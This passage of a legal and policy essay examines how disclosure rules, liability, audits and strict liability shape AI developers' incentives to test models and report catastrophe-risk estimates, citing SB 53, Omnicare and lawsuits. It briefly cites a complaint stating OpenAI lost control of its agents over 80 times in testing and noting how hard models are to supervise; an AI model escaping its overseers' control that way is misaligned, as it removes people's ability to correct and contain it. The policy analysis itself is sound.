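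William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from laziness, arrogance or overconfidence, even if they never thought they were doing wrong, as long as we could reasonably have expected better of them. This seems right about companies. A developer employs people whose job is to know which tests matter, and outsiders keep telling it what it has missed, so it can't easily say that the question never occurred to anyone. Its records may also contain evidence of the knowing wrongdoing that Rosen looks for, such as an email in which a manager admits that a test is necessary and cancels it to meet a launch date.

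Even if Rosen is right that we should excuse the manager, that gives no one a reason to believe her estimate. An evaluator who had a model for one afternoon and used the time well deserves no criticism for missing something, but anyone deciding whether to rely on her conclusion should give it only as much weight as an afternoon's evidence supports. Conversely, a careless developer's estimate can become well supported if other laboratories later test the model thoroughly and get the same answer.

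A sincere "we did everything we could" is a good answer to a judge deciding on a punishment, but it is of little use to an insurer or regulator who needs to know how dangerous the model is. The EU's Code separates blame from risk in its rule for developers without outside evaluators, which lets them proceed but counts the missing evaluation as added uncertainty.

### Rules that discourage testing

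SB 53 requires large developers to publish the results of their risk assessments but lets them choose the tests. Economists have shown that this sort of rule can backfire. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied a seller who can test a product and buyers who can't see whether he has tested it.

If the law lets sellers hide bad results, buyers will be suspicious of any seller who publishes nothing, since he may have run the test and failed. To reassure them, he has to run the test and publish a good result. But if the law requires everyone who runs the test to publish the result, and sellers obey it, buyers can conclude only that a silent seller never ran it. In the release example, wary customers who had assumed that the developer was hiding a flag, and that the risk was therefore 0.70%, might now accept its figure of 0.1%, and the developer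 would lose its main reason to test.

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) that firms also look harder for dangers when they can keep bad news to themselves. For example, suppose that a published flag would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business, and a published clear result would gain it $50 million. If it has to publish, the test changes its expected profit by

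88.6% × $50 million − 11.4% × $1 billion ≈ −$70 million,

so it won't run the test even if the test is free. If it can hide a flag, it expects to gain about $44 million and will run it. It would then at least know that its model had failed, and might fix it or keep it back. A secret test could protect the public better than no test, but only if the developer acts on what it learns.

Lawsuits also give companies a reason not to look for problems. California's complaint relies on OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and on its published research on how hard its models are to supervise. A company that had never looked for such incidents would have had fewer to admit. But California also accuses OpenAI of refusing to describe all the incidents it knows about.

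Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that if governments refuse to regulate until they have strong evidence of harm, the companies best placed to collect that evidence have a reason not to. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues conclude that AI regulation should first aim to get the evidence produced.

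### Rules that discourage speaking

Omnicare argued that if courts examined the basis of opinions, companies would stop giving them and investors would lose useful information. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument, saying that Congress had already made that choice and that nothing suggested liability for false statements of fact had stopped companies from disclosing facts.

The worry is more serious for AI developers. A company that wants to sell shares must describe its business, but no American law requires a developer to give a numerical probability of catastrophe. A developer that fears lawsuits can replace "0.1%" with "low", which satisfies SB 53 just as well and is much harder to prove misleading.

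In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop conduct that they say endangers the public. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and also quotes warnings from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The groups treat these statements as largely true and ask why the companies are still building the technology. That is a fair question, but executives who see their candour used against their companies may keep future estimates to themselves.

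If courts punished only estimates that were too low, developers could avoid accusations of hiding a danger by exaggerating it. Readers could then no longer tell which warnings the developers meant. SB 53's exception helps by letting a developer that has looked carefully give its honest best estimate, high or low, without fearing a penalty if it turns out to be wrong.

### Comparing the remedies

The most direct way to stop developers from avoiding bad news is to require the test. A developer that has to run it gains nothing by preferring not to know, and nobody has to argue about its starting estimate. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI proposed a similar requirement, an amendment to SB 53 that would make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. But required tests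 go out of date, and a company can run one with so little effort that it finds nothing. They work best where the method is well established and safe, as monitoring is.

Outside audits deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough. If a developer could save $125 million by skipping a test and claiming to have run it, and auditors would catch this half the time, the penalty would have to exceed $250 million to make honesty cheaper. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, and the $10 million in an earlier version of the bill would also have been far too little. The Unfair Competition Law's penalties are only $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. Most of the deterrence would have to come from court orders, lost profits and damage to the company's reputation.

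A rule requiring developers to list the important tests they hadn't run would be a very small burden. It would address the concern in *Omnicare* and make deliberate ignorance visible to regulators and journalists. Developers should have to give a reason for each omission, to distinguish tests skipped because they were too dangerous to run from tests skipped for fear of the result.

Strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, however careful they were. This also gives them a reason to find out how dangerous their models are, because they will pay for the harm if they underestimate the danger. A court needn't decide whether the developer's estimate was reasonable or whether a test was worth running. Polinsky and Shavell also found that under strict liability it doesn't matter whether disclosure is compulsory, because a firm that will pay for the harm anyway gains nothing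 by hiding the risk.

That result depends on the firm being able to pay, which no developer could do after a large enough catastrophe. The advocacy groups' complaint cites an amended version of Anthropic's registration statement, from 10 November 2026, which warns that even the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Strict liability for a statement, rather than for harm, has a different problem. A catastrophe wouldn't prove that 0.1% was the wrong estimate, because events with a 0.1% chance do sometimes happen.

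The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages for the risk of a disaster too large for the developer to pay for. For example, if an accident caused $10 million of damage but had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion, the developer would owe about $500 million more. Someone would still have to estimate that chance, but the court would have logs and witnesses from an actual accident, and the prospect of such damages would have given the developer good reason to run its tests beforehand.
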